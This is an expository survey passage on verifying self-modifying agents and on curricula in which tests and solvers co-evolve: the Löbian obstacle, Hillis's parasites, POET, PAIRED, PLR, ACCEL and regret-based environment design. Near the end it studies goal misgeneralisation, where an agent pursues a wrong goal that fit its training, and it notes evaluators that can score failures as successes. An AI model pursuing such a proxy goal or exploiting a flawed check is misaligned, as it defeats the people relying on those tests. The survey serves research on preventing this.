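*Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, a 2013 paper by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, tries to express this kind of approval in formal logic. It studies "tiling" agents, which approve the construction of agents very similar to themselves. Suppose an agent acts only when it can prove from its axioms that the action is safe, and it wants to build a successor with the same axioms and the same rule. It can prove that the successor will act only on proofs of safety. To approve the successor, it must also prove that any action with such a proof really is safe, and it cannot. The paper calls this problem the Löbian obstacle, after a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955.

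By Löb's theorem, a set of axioms that proves "if these axioms prove X, then X is true" also proves X. This follows from Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, which shows that only an inconsistent set of axioms can prove its own consistency. Suppose the axioms prove the quoted statement, and add "X is false" as a new axiom. The enlarged set then proves that the original axioms don't prove X, which amounts to proving its own consistency. The enlarged set is therefore inconsistent, which means that the original axioms prove X.

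*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) explains that a proof system can't prove that its proofs of a statement would be correct unless it can already prove that statement. An agent relying on such a system would have to prove in advance that each action its successor might take is safe, which it can't do if it can't predict the successor's choices. It could approve a successor with weaker axioms, but then each generation could prove less than the one before.

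### Partial solutions

Some attempts to get around the obstacle still require proofs but restrict the successor. ZFC, the standard set of axioms for mathematics, can't prove itself consistent if it is consistent, but *Formalizing the presumption of independence* notes that it can prove the consistency of any finite set of its axioms. An agent using ZFC could therefore trust a successor that uses a fixed finite set, at least about claims such as "this program never deletes a file". If that claim were false, the program would delete a file after finitely many steps. Axioms strong enough to follow those steps would prove the deletion, so if they were consistent, they couldn't also prove the claim. The successor would face the same obstacle with its own successors.

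In *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Nik Weaver replaces provability with assertibility. A system of arithmetic that uses assertibility can, in a sense, verify its own soundness. Weaver finds delegating to a second agent harder to justify than taking a single action, because the first agent has to endorse every judgement the second might make. He also considers the simpler option of forbidding the machine to rewrite certain parts of its code, which avoids part of the problem but prevents those parts from ever improving.

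*Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) weakens the logic that describes what an agent knows and believes. The agent's beliefs are consistent and rest on strong evidence, but it doesn't always know whether it knows something. Löb's theorem no longer follows in this logic, but the agent is less certain about its own reasoning. That may be reasonable for an agent that has to learn about the world from imperfect evidence.

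Other researchers have replaced proof with probability. *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* describes an early result of this kind and states that the result doesn't resolve the Löbian obstacle. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason probabilistically. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties from one version to the next. Demski and colleagues sketch basic results showing this for agents that maximise expected utility. This approach suits realistic systems better, since they will rarely have proofs about the outside world, but an agent can be confident in its successor and still be wrong.

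MIRI concedes in its report that real agents are unlikely to base their behavior entirely on formal proofs. It defends studying proofs as the best formal model of abstract reasoning available at the time, and hopes the results will carry over to other methods.

### Ordinary systems with bounded tests

Moser and colleagues' impossibility theorems show that every automatic gate fails on some candidate. They don't show that such candidates are common, or that a system will produce one by accident, so a gate could still work perfectly on every change a particular system proposes. Programmers routinely prove things about particular programs even though no algorithm can do it for all of them, partly because they write those programs in ways that make proofs possible. A self-improving system could do the same by limiting its changes to a simple language, or to settings that can't run the gate.

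Most real self-improvement loops have time limits and finite lists of candidates, so undecidability isn't their main problem. The drift example is more relevant to them, because it requires only a difference between what the test measures and what people want. Scrivens's bound may also be relevant, but only if safe and unsafe changes overlap in the information available to the gate.

*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) makes a much stronger claim, arguing that no algorithm can certify the safety of any system that can run arbitrary programs and keep modifying itself. It relies on the theorems of Rice and Gödel for systems with unlimited memory, and on Trakhtenbrot's theorem for finite hardware. Trakhtenbrot's theorem implies that no algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary logical statement holds in every finite structure. But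 that theorem covers finite structures of every size, while a particular computer has a fixed amount of memory, so a checker could in principle go through all its possible states, though there are usually far too many.

Rice's theorem rules out only a method that works for every program. For example, an interpreter could let programs rewrite themselves indefinitely and, given enough memory, compute anything a computer can, but have no instruction for writing to a disk. It would then be easy to prove that none of these programs will ever delete a file, as long as they can't change the interpreter.

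## Experiments in which tests and solvers evolve together

The theorems don't show how well tests and gates work in practice, but experiments can measure this. The oldest of these experiments use simulated evolution, in which a computer scores a population of candidate solutions and makes the next generation from altered copies of the better ones. In co-evolution, the tests form a second population, and each population's scores depend on the other.

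### Sorting networks and their parasites

*Co-evolving Parasites Improve Simulated Evolution as an Optimization Procedure* (Hillis, 1990) evolved sorting networks, which are fixed lists of comparisons. Each comparison swaps the values at two positions if they are out of order. A network can sort three numbers by comparing positions 1 and 2, then 2 and 3, then 1 and 2 again. Without the last comparison, it still sorts seven of the eight lists of zeros and ones, and fails only on 1, 1, 0. A network that sorts every list of zeros and ones also sorts every list of numbers, so 2¹⁶ = 65,536 tests are enough to check a 16-input network completely.

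Between 1962 and 1969, researchers reduced the best known 16-input sorting network from 65 comparisons to 60. Hillis placed 65,536 networks on a grid, where each mated with its neighbours. Each network had between 60 and 120 comparisons, and all started with the same 32 comparisons, copied from the best known designs. In the first set-up, a network's score was the share of randomly chosen lists that it sorted. The best network this produced had 65 comparisons. Populations got stuck on decent designs that had to get worse before they could get better. Also, after a few generations, nearly every surviving network passed nearly all the tests, so scores barely differed.

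Hillis then added a population of "parasites". Each parasite was a set of 10 to 20 lists, and it scored a point for every list that the network at its grid position failed to sort. When a flawed design spread, the lists that exposed its flaw spread too, and the design lost its advantage. The best network from these runs had 61 comparisons, one more than the record.

Anyone can confirm that result without relying on the parasites, by counting the comparisons and running all 65,536 tests. It is less clear how much of the gain came from the parasites, because Hillis compares the best network from each set-up and gives no averages. Each generation also needed less computation when the tests evolved, so some of those runs lasted tens of thousands of generations, compared with at most 5,000 for the others. More time might not have helped the others, though, because they tended to get stuck after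 a few hundred generations.

### When one side always wins

Selection becomes random when every solver fails every test, just as it does when every solver passes. Researchers call this disengagement.

Cartlidge and Bullock, in *Caring versus Sharing*, produced disengagement with two populations of 25 strings, each with 100 bits that start as zeros. Each string meets five opponents per generation and scores when it has more ones than its opponent. Mutations set a bit to 1 half the time in the "host" population and three quarters of the time in the "parasite" population. The parasites therefore improve faster, and once every parasite beats every host, all members of a population score the same and selection has no effect. Mutation then pulls the hosts back towards 50 ones and the parasites towards 75. In one typical run, the populations were disengaged from generation 250 to generation 500,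 when a lucky mutation closed the gap.

Their remedy is to reward parasites for winning often but not always. A parasite's fitness is 2x/λ − x²/λ², where x is its number of wins divided by the best parasite's. With λ = 0.75, the best parasite has a fitness of 0.89, while one that wins three quarters as often has a fitness of 1. In a run with this rule, the populations stayed engaged and both reached a high level. Lowering λ too far made the populations stagnate because there was too little pressure to improve.

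Meeting more opponents also helps. Watson and Pollack's *Coevolutionary Dynamics in a Minimal Substrate* (2001) used similar "number games", in which an observer can see each player's true quality but selection uses only contest results. According to Noble's *Co-evolutionary Design II*, two populations of 25 both climbed to the maximum when each player met 15 opponents, but periodically disengaged when each met only one.

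### Beating the last generation without improving

Populations can also stay engaged without improving. Suppose everyone in a population plays rock. Paper beats rock, so paper takes over, then scissors, then rock again. Each generation beats the one before, yet the fourth is identical to the first and would lose to the second. This happens because superiority is non-transitive, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C while C beats A.

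Forgetting makes such cycles possible in more complex games. If a skill works only against opponents that have disappeared, selection no longer preserves it, and mutations can erode it. Those opponents can then return and win.

One of Watson and Pollack's games has this structure even though every player has an obvious quality. A player is a pair of numbers, both better when higher, and a contest compares only the number on which the two players are closer. Funes and Pujals give an example of a cycle in *Dynamic Properties of Minimal Algorithms for Coevolution*. The player (−1, 2) beats (2, 1) because their second numbers are closer and 2 is more than 1. Then (0, 0) beats (−1, 2) on the first number. Each winner has a lower total than the player it beat, with totals falling from 3 to 1 to 0. Finally, (2, 1) beats (0, 0) on the second number, which completes the cycle. In a ten-number version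 of the game, according to Noble, co-evolution could push true quality down.

Another version compares the players only on the number where they differ most. A player can then win by getting far ahead on one number, whatever happens to its other numbers, and the populations specialised in a few numbers at a time.

But cycles in a game don't always prevent progress. Funes and Pujals studied an algorithm that keeps one player and replaces it whenever a random mutant beats it. In the two-number game, a mutant wins if the smaller of its two changes is upward. The larger change is as likely to go down as up, so it averages out, and the smaller changes add up to steady progress on both numbers. In a perfectly balanced game, where the winning changes average to zero, the same algorithm wanders at random. In a third kind of game, it moves steadily in a direction where its early ancestors would beat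 it. Generating more mutants per generation fixes this case but not the balanced one. These results assume the numbers have no upper limit. With a limit, the algorithm may never settle on the best player even if one exists.

Wins against current opponents can mislead, so researchers also test players against older ones. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (Nolfi and Pagliuca, 2025) distinguishes progress against current opponents (local), earlier opponents (historical) and all possible opponents (global). The usual chart, called a CIAO plot, shows how current players perform against opponents from earlier generations. Regular cycles appear as bands in these plots, but *Unpicking Tartan CIAO Plots* (Cartlidge and Bullock, 2004) found that the plots are ambiguous when the cycles are irregular.

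### A small set of tests that ranks like all of them

Running every possible test is usually infeasible and, in principle, unnecessary. In *Learning the Ideal Evaluation Function*, de Jong and Pollack call a set of tests complete for a group of solvers if, whenever solver A outscores solver B on some possible test, A also outscores B on a test in the set. One test for each ordered pair of solvers is enough, so 100 solvers need at most 100 × 99 = 9,900 tests, even if there are infinitely many to choose from.

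De Jong and Pollack compare solvers by treating each test as a separate objective. Solver a ranks above solver b if it scores at least as well on every test in the set and better on at least one. They proved that, with a complete set of tests, this ranking matches a direct comparison on the underlying skills that matter, even if nobody knows what those skills are. Suppose a ranks above b on the complete set. If any test anywhere favored b, the set would contain one that did, so no test favors b. Therefore b is not better at any skill, and the test on which a scores better shows that a is better at some skill. The proof in the other direction is similar.

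The method ranks none of rock, paper and scissors above another, because each beats a different one when all three are used as tests. This prevents false progress, but in a problem with many skills, most pairs of solvers may be incomparable, which leaves selection little basis for choosing between them.

The proof assumes that a solver can score higher than another on some test only if it is better at some underlying skill, and that every such advantage shows up on some test. The late answers in the previous section break the first condition, because a solver can score higher on a timed test just by reaching the right answer sooner. The ranking also omits any skill that none of the tests available to the generator measure, however complete the test set is.

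The theorem also doesn't provide a way to find the tests. A generator that produces every possible test with some positive probability, and keeps each one that makes a new distinction, will eventually complete the set, but there is no limit on how long this could take. If no test has yet separated two solvers, the results don't show whether the solvers are equally good or the right test is still missing. The system also needs new tests when new solvers appear.

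De Jong and Pollack based their DELPHI algorithm on this idea. It replaces a solver only with one that ranks above it, and a test only with an altered copy that keeps all the test's distinctions between solvers and adds at least one. They tried it on a game with five numbers per player, where each test checks only one number and 86% of the mutations that raise a number also lower another. DELPHI improved on all five numbers, while methods with looser rules for replacing tests neglected some of them and even got worse.

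Real games may need fewer tests than the upper limit. *The challenge of accurate evaluation* describes a tiny version of Nim, a game where players take matches from rows. The second player has nine strategies that differ in their results. Five of these are enough to place every first-player strategy on a two-dimensional map, and a strategy's position on the map shows its result against all nine.

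### Archives of old opponents

The common practical remedy for forgetting is to keep an archive of past opponents, but testing against all of them takes more matches as the archive grows. With 25,000 opponents in the archive, testing 40 new players against all of them takes a million matches per generation. Nolfi and Pagliuca instead drew 10 opponents at random each generation, which takes 400 matches. But each opponent then appears only about once in 2,500 generations, so a weakness that only a few old opponents can exploit may go undetected for a long time.

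One experiment compared four methods on simulated robots, with predators that try to touch prey as quickly as possible. Each method had 10 runs of 75 billion simulation steps. The best predators from all the runs then competed against the best prey from all the runs. A predator's score is the share of the time limit left when it catches the prey.

| Method | How it chooses opponents | Average predator score |
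|---|---|---|
| Archive | Random past champions | 0.28 |
| Maxsolve* | The same, but the archive holds at most 25,000 and drops weaker ones | 0.34 |
| Archive* | Random past champions from 10 populations with a shared archive | 0.42 |
| Generalist | Current opponents, some of them held back for checking | 0.57 |

The first three methods improved in the long run but got worse for periods along the way. Only the Generalist method, which has no archive, improved consistently from each phase of evolution to the next. It trains copies of 10 robots against 10 opponents for 20 generations, then tests them against all 80 current opponents, including the 70 they didn't train on. A copy replaces an existing robot only if it does better on that wider test, which screens out changes that help only against familiar opponents.

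Even so, a prey that moved back and forth could neutralise one of the Generalist predators, which caught most prey, by making it spin on the spot. Go programs trained against themselves have also turned out to have blind spots. The opponents from other runs are a better check than a run's own archive, but they had the same bodies, arena and learning algorithm, so they might share weaknesses that a different kind of opponent would expose.

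### POET and its successor

Tests can also be landscapes instead of opponents. In *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019) evolved obstacle courses for a simulated two-legged walker. POET starts with one walker on nearly flat ground and builds up a collection of terrains, each paired with a walker that trains on it. It regularly makes new terrains by altering those whose walkers are doing well, for example by widening gaps or raising stumps.

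POET considers a new terrain only if an existing walker scores at least 50 and no more than 300 on it, which excludes terrains that are too hard to start learning on or too easy to teach the walker more. A score of 230 counts as solving a terrain. Among the terrains that pass, POET prefers those least like the ones it has already had. The score limits serve the same purpose as Cartlidge and Bullock's moderated parasites. Later methods replaced them with estimates of regret, the gap between the best achievable score and the agent's score.

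POET also tries walkers on each other's terrains and replaces any that a newcomer outperforms. In one case, a walker trained only on flat ground shuffled along on one knee and did not learn to stand up. A copy of it on a terrain with stumps had to stand up to get over them. When POET moved this copy back to flat ground, it outperformed the shuffling walker.

For comparison, Wang and colleagues trained new walkers directly on difficult terrains that POET had created and solved. These walkers often learned to stop in front of an obstacle, which avoids the penalty for falling. In a second comparison, training started on easy ground that gradually became more like the target terrain, but this also failed on the hardest terrains. This is good evidence that POET's indirect route taught skills that the two more direct routes didn't. But the test set contained only terrains POET had solved, so it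 excluded any that direct training could solve and POET couldn't. The comparisons therefore don't show that POET would do better on a terrain someone else chose in advance.

The successor, *Enhanced POET* (2020), generates terrains with a small neural network, which allows far more varied shapes than POET's handful of settings did. It also measures a terrain's novelty by how the walkers rank on it. Two terrains that look different count as similar if all the walkers rank in the same order on both, much as de Jong and Pollack value a test for the distinctions it makes. The number of new terrains created and later solved kept rising throughout the run, whereas the original POET's count levelled off. Because the count comes entirely from the system's own tests, it could keep rising without the walkers getting any better on ordinary ground.

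### Environments written by foundation models

POET could vary only the features that its designers had described in advance. A foundation model, a large model trained on broad data, can write a new environment as a program. In *OMNI-EPIC* (Faldor, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a language model reads an archive of earlier tasks and proposes one that should be both learnable and interesting. It then writes code for the simulated world, the reward and the check for success. A second filter uses a model to reject tasks that are not interestingly different from similar ones in the archive, and a simulated robot trains on the rest. The full system produced more varied tasks than versions without the archive or the judgement of interest. It also learned more tasks that counted as new and interesting, although a language model made that judgement.

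In November 2025, Google DeepMind introduced SIMA 2, an agent that plays video games and acts in other virtual worlds. After initial training on human demonstrations, it can practise in unfamiliar games on tasks that the language model Gemini sets and scores, and its recorded attempts help to train the next version. DeepMind also used this loop in worlds generated by another of its models, Genie 3. The agent improved on tasks it had previously failed, without further human demonstrations. But if Gemini scores a failure as a success, the next version may learn to repeat the failure.

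*Digital Red Queen*, published by Kumar and colleagues in January 2026, uses a language model to evolve programs for Core War, a game in which programs try to crash each other inside a simulated computer. Each round evolves a program to beat all the previous ones, so the earlier programs serve as the test. Over many rounds, the programs also became better against human-written programs that were not used in the evolution. Separate runs converged on similar behavior, which suggests that they were finding strategies that work generally in Core War, not only ways to beat their own predecessors.

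## Experiments with environments chosen by regret

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) used regret to choose environments, instead of score limits like POET's. Regret is the best achievable score minus the agent's score. They named the general problem unsupervised environment design. People specify what can vary, such as the position of the walls in a maze, and a program chooses the layouts, called levels, to train on.

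### Why lowering the agent's score isn't enough

An obvious way to find an agent's weaknesses is to train a generator that tries to make the agent's score as low as possible. Suppose it can choose between three levels:

| Level | Best possible score | Agent's score | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open room | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Maze | 1 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Room with the goal walled off | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A generator that tries to lower the agent's score picks the room with the goal walled off, where the agent can't learn anything, while one that maximises regret picks the maze. Regret is zero in the walled-off room because no agent could do better there, and zero in the open room because the agent already gets the best possible score.

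Dennis and colleagues observed the difference on a simulated hopping robot. The generator could push on the robot's joints, and the researchers raised the limit on how hard it could push across 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached its maximum, the score-lowering generator kept the robot's score at zero for the rest of the run, while a generator based on regret kept the task possible.

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed the underlying rule, minimax regret, in 1951. Under this rule, the best policy is the one whose largest regret on any level is smallest. The agent in the table has a largest regret of 0.8. An agent that scored 0.9 in the open room and 0.7 in the maze would have a largest regret of 0.3, so it would be the better agent under minimax regret. Comparing their worst scores would rank the two agents equally, because both score 0 when the goal is walled off.

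Minimax regret selects a policy that succeeds on every solvable level, if such a policy exists and successes score clearly higher than failures. Suppose successes score between 0.8 and 1, and failures between 0 and 0.1. A policy that succeeds on every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2 on any of them. A policy that fails on even one has a regret of at least 0.7 on that level, so it is not selected.

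Dennis and colleagues also proved that the agent has a minimax regret policy if the generator maximises regret and training reaches a Nash equilibrium, where neither side could do better by changing only its own behavior. Training may never reach one. In *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025) consider it unlikely when both sides are neural networks, because the usual proofs of convergence don't apply to them.

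### Estimating regret with a second agent

To calculate regret, a program needs to know the best possible score, which is unknown for most levels. Dennis and colleagues' method, PAIRED, uses a second agent to estimate it. The protagonist is the agent they want to train, and the antagonist's score stands in for the best possible one. Each round has four steps:

1. The generator builds a level. For a maze, it places the agent, then the goal, then one obstacle at a time.
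2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the level several times.
3. The program subtracts the protagonist's average score from the antagonist's best score to estimate the regret.
4. Reinforcement learning adjusts the protagonist to reduce this estimate, and adjusts the antagonist and the generator to increase it.

The generator gains nothing by walling off the goal, because both agents then score zero. When the antagonist does reach a goal, its route proves that the level can be solved. If agents earn more for finishing sooner, the generator does best with the easiest levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. Once the protagonist learns to solve those, the generator has to find harder ones.

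The researchers then tested the protagonists on mazes designed by people. The protagonists solved a maze called Labyrinth in 40% of attempts and another called Maze in 18%. Agents trained against a score-lowering generator solved them in 10% and 0% of attempts, and agents trained on random levels never solved either. Each percentage comes from only 50 attempts, so the exact rates are uncertain.

The antagonist's ability limits the regret PAIRED can measure. In the maze from the table, an antagonist that scores 1 gives the correct regret of 0.8. If it scores only 0.3, the estimate is 0.1, even though the protagonist could improve by 0.8. If neither agent can solve a level, the estimate is zero, as it is for a walled-off goal. The generator then gets no reward for building the level, however much the protagonist could learn from it. The antagonist learns by the same method on the same levels,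 so it is likely to miss many of the same solutions as the protagonist.

PAIRED often fell short of this ceiling. Mediratta, Jiang and colleagues (2023) found in *Stabilizing Unsupervised Environment Design with a Learned Adversary* that PAIRED's generator tended to settle on a narrow range of designs. A maze has more than 169 settings, and the generator gets no feedback until it has chosen them all. On simulated race tracks, the protagonist fell behind early and still couldn't drive simple round tracks after five million steps. The antagonist could, so the generator had no incentive to build anything else.

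Mediratta and colleagues tested two changes to PAIRED. They rewarded the generator and both agents for making more varied choices, and they trained the protagonist to copy the antagonist. On 12 test mazes, the original PAIRED had an average success rate of 24%. The reward for variety alone raised this to 45%, copying alone lowered it to 18%, and the two together raised it to 59%. A simpler method that doesn't train a generator reached 64%.

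### Replaying and editing levels

The simpler method is a version of prioritised level replay (PLR). PLR draws levels at random, estimates the agent's regret on each, and stores those with the highest estimates so the agent can train on them again. The estimates go out of date as the agent learns, so the replay rule in *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2022) favors levels with old estimates as well as those with high ones.

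*Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) showed that the equilibrium guarantee can also hold when levels are chosen from such a store instead of made by a trained generator. But the original PLR also trains on newly drawn random levels, which weakens the guarantee. If scores range from 0 to 1 and a fraction p of training uses replayed levels, the agent's largest regret at equilibrium may be up to 2(1 − p) above the minimum. With p = 0.95, the excess is at most 0.1. With p = 0.5, the bound is 1, which guarantees nothing because the excess can never be greater than 1.

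Jiang and colleagues therefore used the random levels only to estimate regret and trained the agent only on replayed levels. The agent learned from less data but did better on unfamiliar mazes and race tracks. This version, which they called Robust PLR, reached 64% in the later comparison.

PLR can only store levels that were drawn at random. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to replayed levels and keeps the edited levels that have high estimated regret. It starts with something simple, such as an empty room, and adds or removes a few blocks at a time. This works if levels similar to a high-regret level tend to have high regret too.

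In mazes 51 squares wide, far larger than the ones used in training, ACCEL agents succeeded in 53% of attempts and PLR agents in 25%. The other methods in the comparison failed. The successful agents roughly followed the left-hand wall, a strategy that solves any maze whose walls are all connected, so they had learned more than the layouts of particular training levels.

ACCEL also did well on POET's walking task. When eight terrain features could vary, its agents reached almost 75% of the best possible score, nearly three times PLR's result. With five features, the researchers tested agents on new terrains that combined high stumps, wide gaps and rough ground. ACCEL agents succeeded in 12% of attempts and PLR agents in 1%. On stairs, which hadn't appeared in training, the success rates were 12% for ACCEL and 2% for PLR.

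ACCEL used less than 0.5% as many simulation steps as POET, but it aims to train one agent for all terrains, while POET aims to train a specialist for each. The ten ACCEL agents rarely succeeded on six difficult terrains based on ones that POET had solved, although nine of them solved at least one terrain at least once in 100 attempts. ACCEL also benefits from starting with simple levels, especially on the walking task, so someone has to know what a simple level looks like.

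### When regret can't fall any further

An agent can have high regret even when it has nothing left to learn. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a T-shaped corridor with a goal at the end of one arm. The agent can't see which arm has the goal, and scores 1 for choosing correctly and −1 for choosing wrongly. If it guesses at random, its average score is 0 and its regret is 1. If it always turned left, its regret would be 0 when the goal was on the left and 2 when it was on the right, so guessing at random is the minimax regret policy.

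Suppose the generator can also choose ordinary mazes, where reaching the goal scores 0.9 and failing scores 0. An agent that fails every maze has a regret of 0.9 there, which is less than its regret in the corridors. The generator keeps choosing corridors, where the agent can't improve, and the agent never practises on mazes. This satisfies the equilibrium guarantee, which only limits regret to at most 1 on each level. Beukman and colleagues call this problem regret stagnation.

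They also demonstrated it in a game with 64 levers, only one of which was correct. The agent could see which lever was correct on some levels but not on others, where the rewards and penalties were ten times larger. Guessing when the answer is hidden has a regret of about 19.7, while the worst choice when it is visible has a regret of 2. Robust PLR, using exact regret instead of an estimate, therefore trained the agent almost entirely on levels with hidden answers. The agent learned to guess, and continued to fail on levels where it could see the answer.

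Beukman and colleagues' remedy, ReMiDi, trains in rounds. The first round is ordinary minimax regret training. ReMiDi then fixes the agent's behavior in every situation that can arise on the levels chosen so far, removes those levels, and minimizes the largest regret on the rest. In the corridor example, the agent first learns to guess at the junction and then learns to solve mazes, which look different. Each round leaves regret on the earlier levels unchanged. It also can't raise the largest regret on the remaining levels, because the agent can always keep its old policy.

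With ReMiDi, the agent chose the correct lever every time it was visible. On a task with a simulated walking robot, ReMiDi's average score was 344, compared with 126 for Robust PLR.

The proof assumes that every round reaches equilibrium, but the program moves on after a fixed amount of training. The program also requires information about which situations can arise on which levels. Beukman and colleagues designed their experiments to cause stagnation, and they acknowledge that it had not been a major problem on many earlier benchmarks. They attribute this partly to earlier methods' imperfect estimates of regret. If they are right, better estimates could make stagnation more common.

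### Regret estimates and learnability

Replay methods commonly use one of two estimates of regret, and both turned out to be very poor. Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest score the agent has achieved on a level and subtracts the score it currently predicts. Positive value loss measures how much better than predicted an attempt goes, and ignores the moments when it goes worse.

*No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) compared both estimates with the agent's success rate on 2,500 levels of a simulated robot navigation task. The levels ranged evenly from ones the agent never solved to ones it always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the success rate, although true regret on a solvable level falls as the agent succeeds more often. Positive value loss scored many mastered levels as high as levels the agent was still learning. With either estimate, the agent therefore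 spent much of its training on levels from which it had little left to learn.

Rutherford and colleagues proposed choosing levels by learnability instead, defined as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate. Here p is the chance of a success to learn from, and 1 − p is the room for improvement. Learnability is 0.25 when the agent succeeds half the time, 0.09 when it succeeds 10% or 90% of the time, and zero when it always or never succeeds. If the scores in the first table are success rates, the open room and the walled-off goal have a learnability of 0 and the maze has 0.16. In this example, learnability picks the same level as true regret, and calculating it doesn't require knowing the best possible score.

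Their method, Sampling for Learnability, regularly tests the agent on thousands of random levels and keeps those with the highest learnability. By default, half the training levels come from this set and half are random. To evaluate the agents, the researchers ran each one on 10,000 random solvable levels, picked out those where it did worst, and ran it on these again so that bad luck in the first run wouldn't affect its score. On the robot task, all the methods produced similar average success rates, but the agents trained with Sampling for Learnability did better on their worst levels.

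Rutherford and colleagues also tried choosing levels by failure rate, 1 − p, after removing the unsolvable ones. Failure rate is close to true regret on solvable levels, and choosing by it worked about as well as choosing by learnability. This suggests that the problem was the regret estimates, not regret itself. When they left the unsolvable levels in, the same rule did badly because it favored those levels, as a score-lowering generator would.

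Learnability has the same ceiling as PAIRED, since a level that the agent never solves scores zero even if it is solvable. It also requires extra test runs and applies only to tasks that end in success or failure. It doesn't necessarily prevent stagnation either. An agent that guesses in the T-shaped corridor succeeds half the time, so the corridor has the highest possible learnability even though the agent has nothing left to learn there. Some language models that write their own problems (covered in the next section) use similar rewards based on success rates.

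### Environment design in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has tried to make training converge and to estimate regret better. Monette and colleagues proved that training converges in a modified version of the game. Their generator assigns probabilities to a fixed list of levels, earns a bonus for spreading probability across them, and learns faster than the agent. But the proof guarantees only a local equilibrium, where neither side can gain by a small adjustment, so a much better policy may exist. In their experiments, they departed from the proof's assumptions because doing so improved performance, and the resulting method beat earlier ones on two of three tasks.

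*Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) studied mazes that contain a key and a locked door. In most random layouts, the agent can walk around the door. In a few, the door blocks the only route, so the agent has to find the key first. The usual estimates of regret tend to miss these levels. Because the agent rarely succeeds on them, Maximum Monte Carlo has no high score to use for comparison. Positive value loss ignores attempts that go worse than expected.

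Their new estimate of regret is high when the agent does worse than it expected to during an attempt. If its expected score rises to 0.8 and the attempt then fails, a better result was probably possible. Their generator also builds each level while the agent explores it, so the generator gets feedback on each part instead of a single score at the end. With both changes, their method outperformed replay methods by a wide margin in larger mazes, where random drawing rarely produces useful levels. But an overconfident agent may expect to succeed on an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues give a score of zero to any level that the agent has never solved. Their method therefore keeps PAIRED's ceiling.

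*TRACED* (2025) proposes another estimate of regret, while *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability because exact regret is impossible to compute in complex environments. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) varies the task along with the level. *Efficient Unsupervised Environment Design through Hierarchical Policy Representation Learning* (Li, Tio and Varakantham, 2026) addresses cases where the generator can test the agent only a limited number of times. Its generator infers the agent's abilities from results on a set of evaluation levels and learns partly from synthetic data.

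Stable training remains difficult. *Training Stability under Adaptive Curricula* (November 2026) explains that the choice of levels determines what the agent learns, and the agent's behavior determines which levels come next. The agent and the system that chooses levels therefore each have to learn while the other keeps changing.

### Testing whether regret prevents the wrong goal

In goal misgeneralisation, an agent becomes skilled at pursuing a goal that fits its training but not the situations it meets later. For example, a simulated mouse trained in mazes where the cheese is nearly always in the top left corner may learn to go to the corner, and run past the cheese when it is somewhere else. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, tested whether choosing levels by regret can prevent this.

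They first showed why ordinary training may not. If the cheese is outside the corner in 1% of the training mazes and scores range from 0 to 1, a mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 on average. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best average score could therefore produce this mouse. If the cheese is never in the corner after training, the mouse could fail every time.

If the agent can see the whole level, a policy within 0.01 of minimax regret can't fail in this way. Some policy does as well as possible on every level, so the smallest achievable maximum regret is zero. A policy within 0.01 of that loses at most 0.01 on any level, and therefore on any mixture of levels. This guarantee doesn't require people to guess which wrong goal the agent might learn. If the agent can't see everything, the guarantee can be much weaker, for the same reason that training stagnates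 in the T-shaped corridors.

The theorem requires that the generator can produce the levels where the right and wrong goals conflict, and that the reward is correct on those levels.

The experiments used three maze games. In the first, the cheese was usually in the corner. In the second, it was usually on a dish, so the mouse might learn to look for the dish. In the third, the mouse collected keys to open chests. Training mazes usually had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key made sense. Test mazes had 10 keys and 3 chests, so a mouse with the wrong goal would waste time on keys it didn't need. The researchers tested several shares of training levels on which the right and wrong goals conflicted, including zero and values from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10.

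With random levels, the mouse learned the right goal only when the conflicting levels made up about 10% of training in the corner and key games, or about 1% in the dish game. Robust PLR and ACCEL usually picked out the conflicting levels and trained on them more often. In the corner game, every regret-based method learned the right goal at 1%, and some did at much lower shares.

Each method had two versions. One estimated the best possible score on a level as the highest score any attempt had achieved, and the other calculated it exactly with a graph algorithm. ACCEL with the exact calculation was highly robust in all three games, even when only 1 level in 100,000 had conflicting goals. With the estimate, ACCEL did worse in the key game than training on random levels. Chests were rare on the conflicting levels, so the mouse seldom got a high score by chance, and the estimate understated how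 much better the mouse could have done.

The methods also failed when conflicting levels were too rare to find. In the main experiments, ACCEL's edits never turned an ordinary level into a conflicting one. When the researchers allowed such edits, ACCEL could prevent the mouse from learning the wrong goal even if the original training set had no conflicting levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that no one had studied learnability for this problem. It might do worse than regret, because a mouse that always goes to the corner almost never finds cheese elsewhere, so those levels would have near-zero learnability.

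The most reliable version therefore depended on an anchor, a fixed source of truth from outside the training loop. A graph algorithm can find the best route through a small maze, but nothing comparable exists for most tasks people want AI systems to do. Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that more capable systems should be better at finding high-regret levels, so the method would become more effective as AI improves. But a better search wouldn't correct a faulty reward. If the programmers had rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, because the cheese had always been there, a mouse that ignored the cheese and went to the corner would have no regret on any level.

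## Experiments with language models that write their own problems

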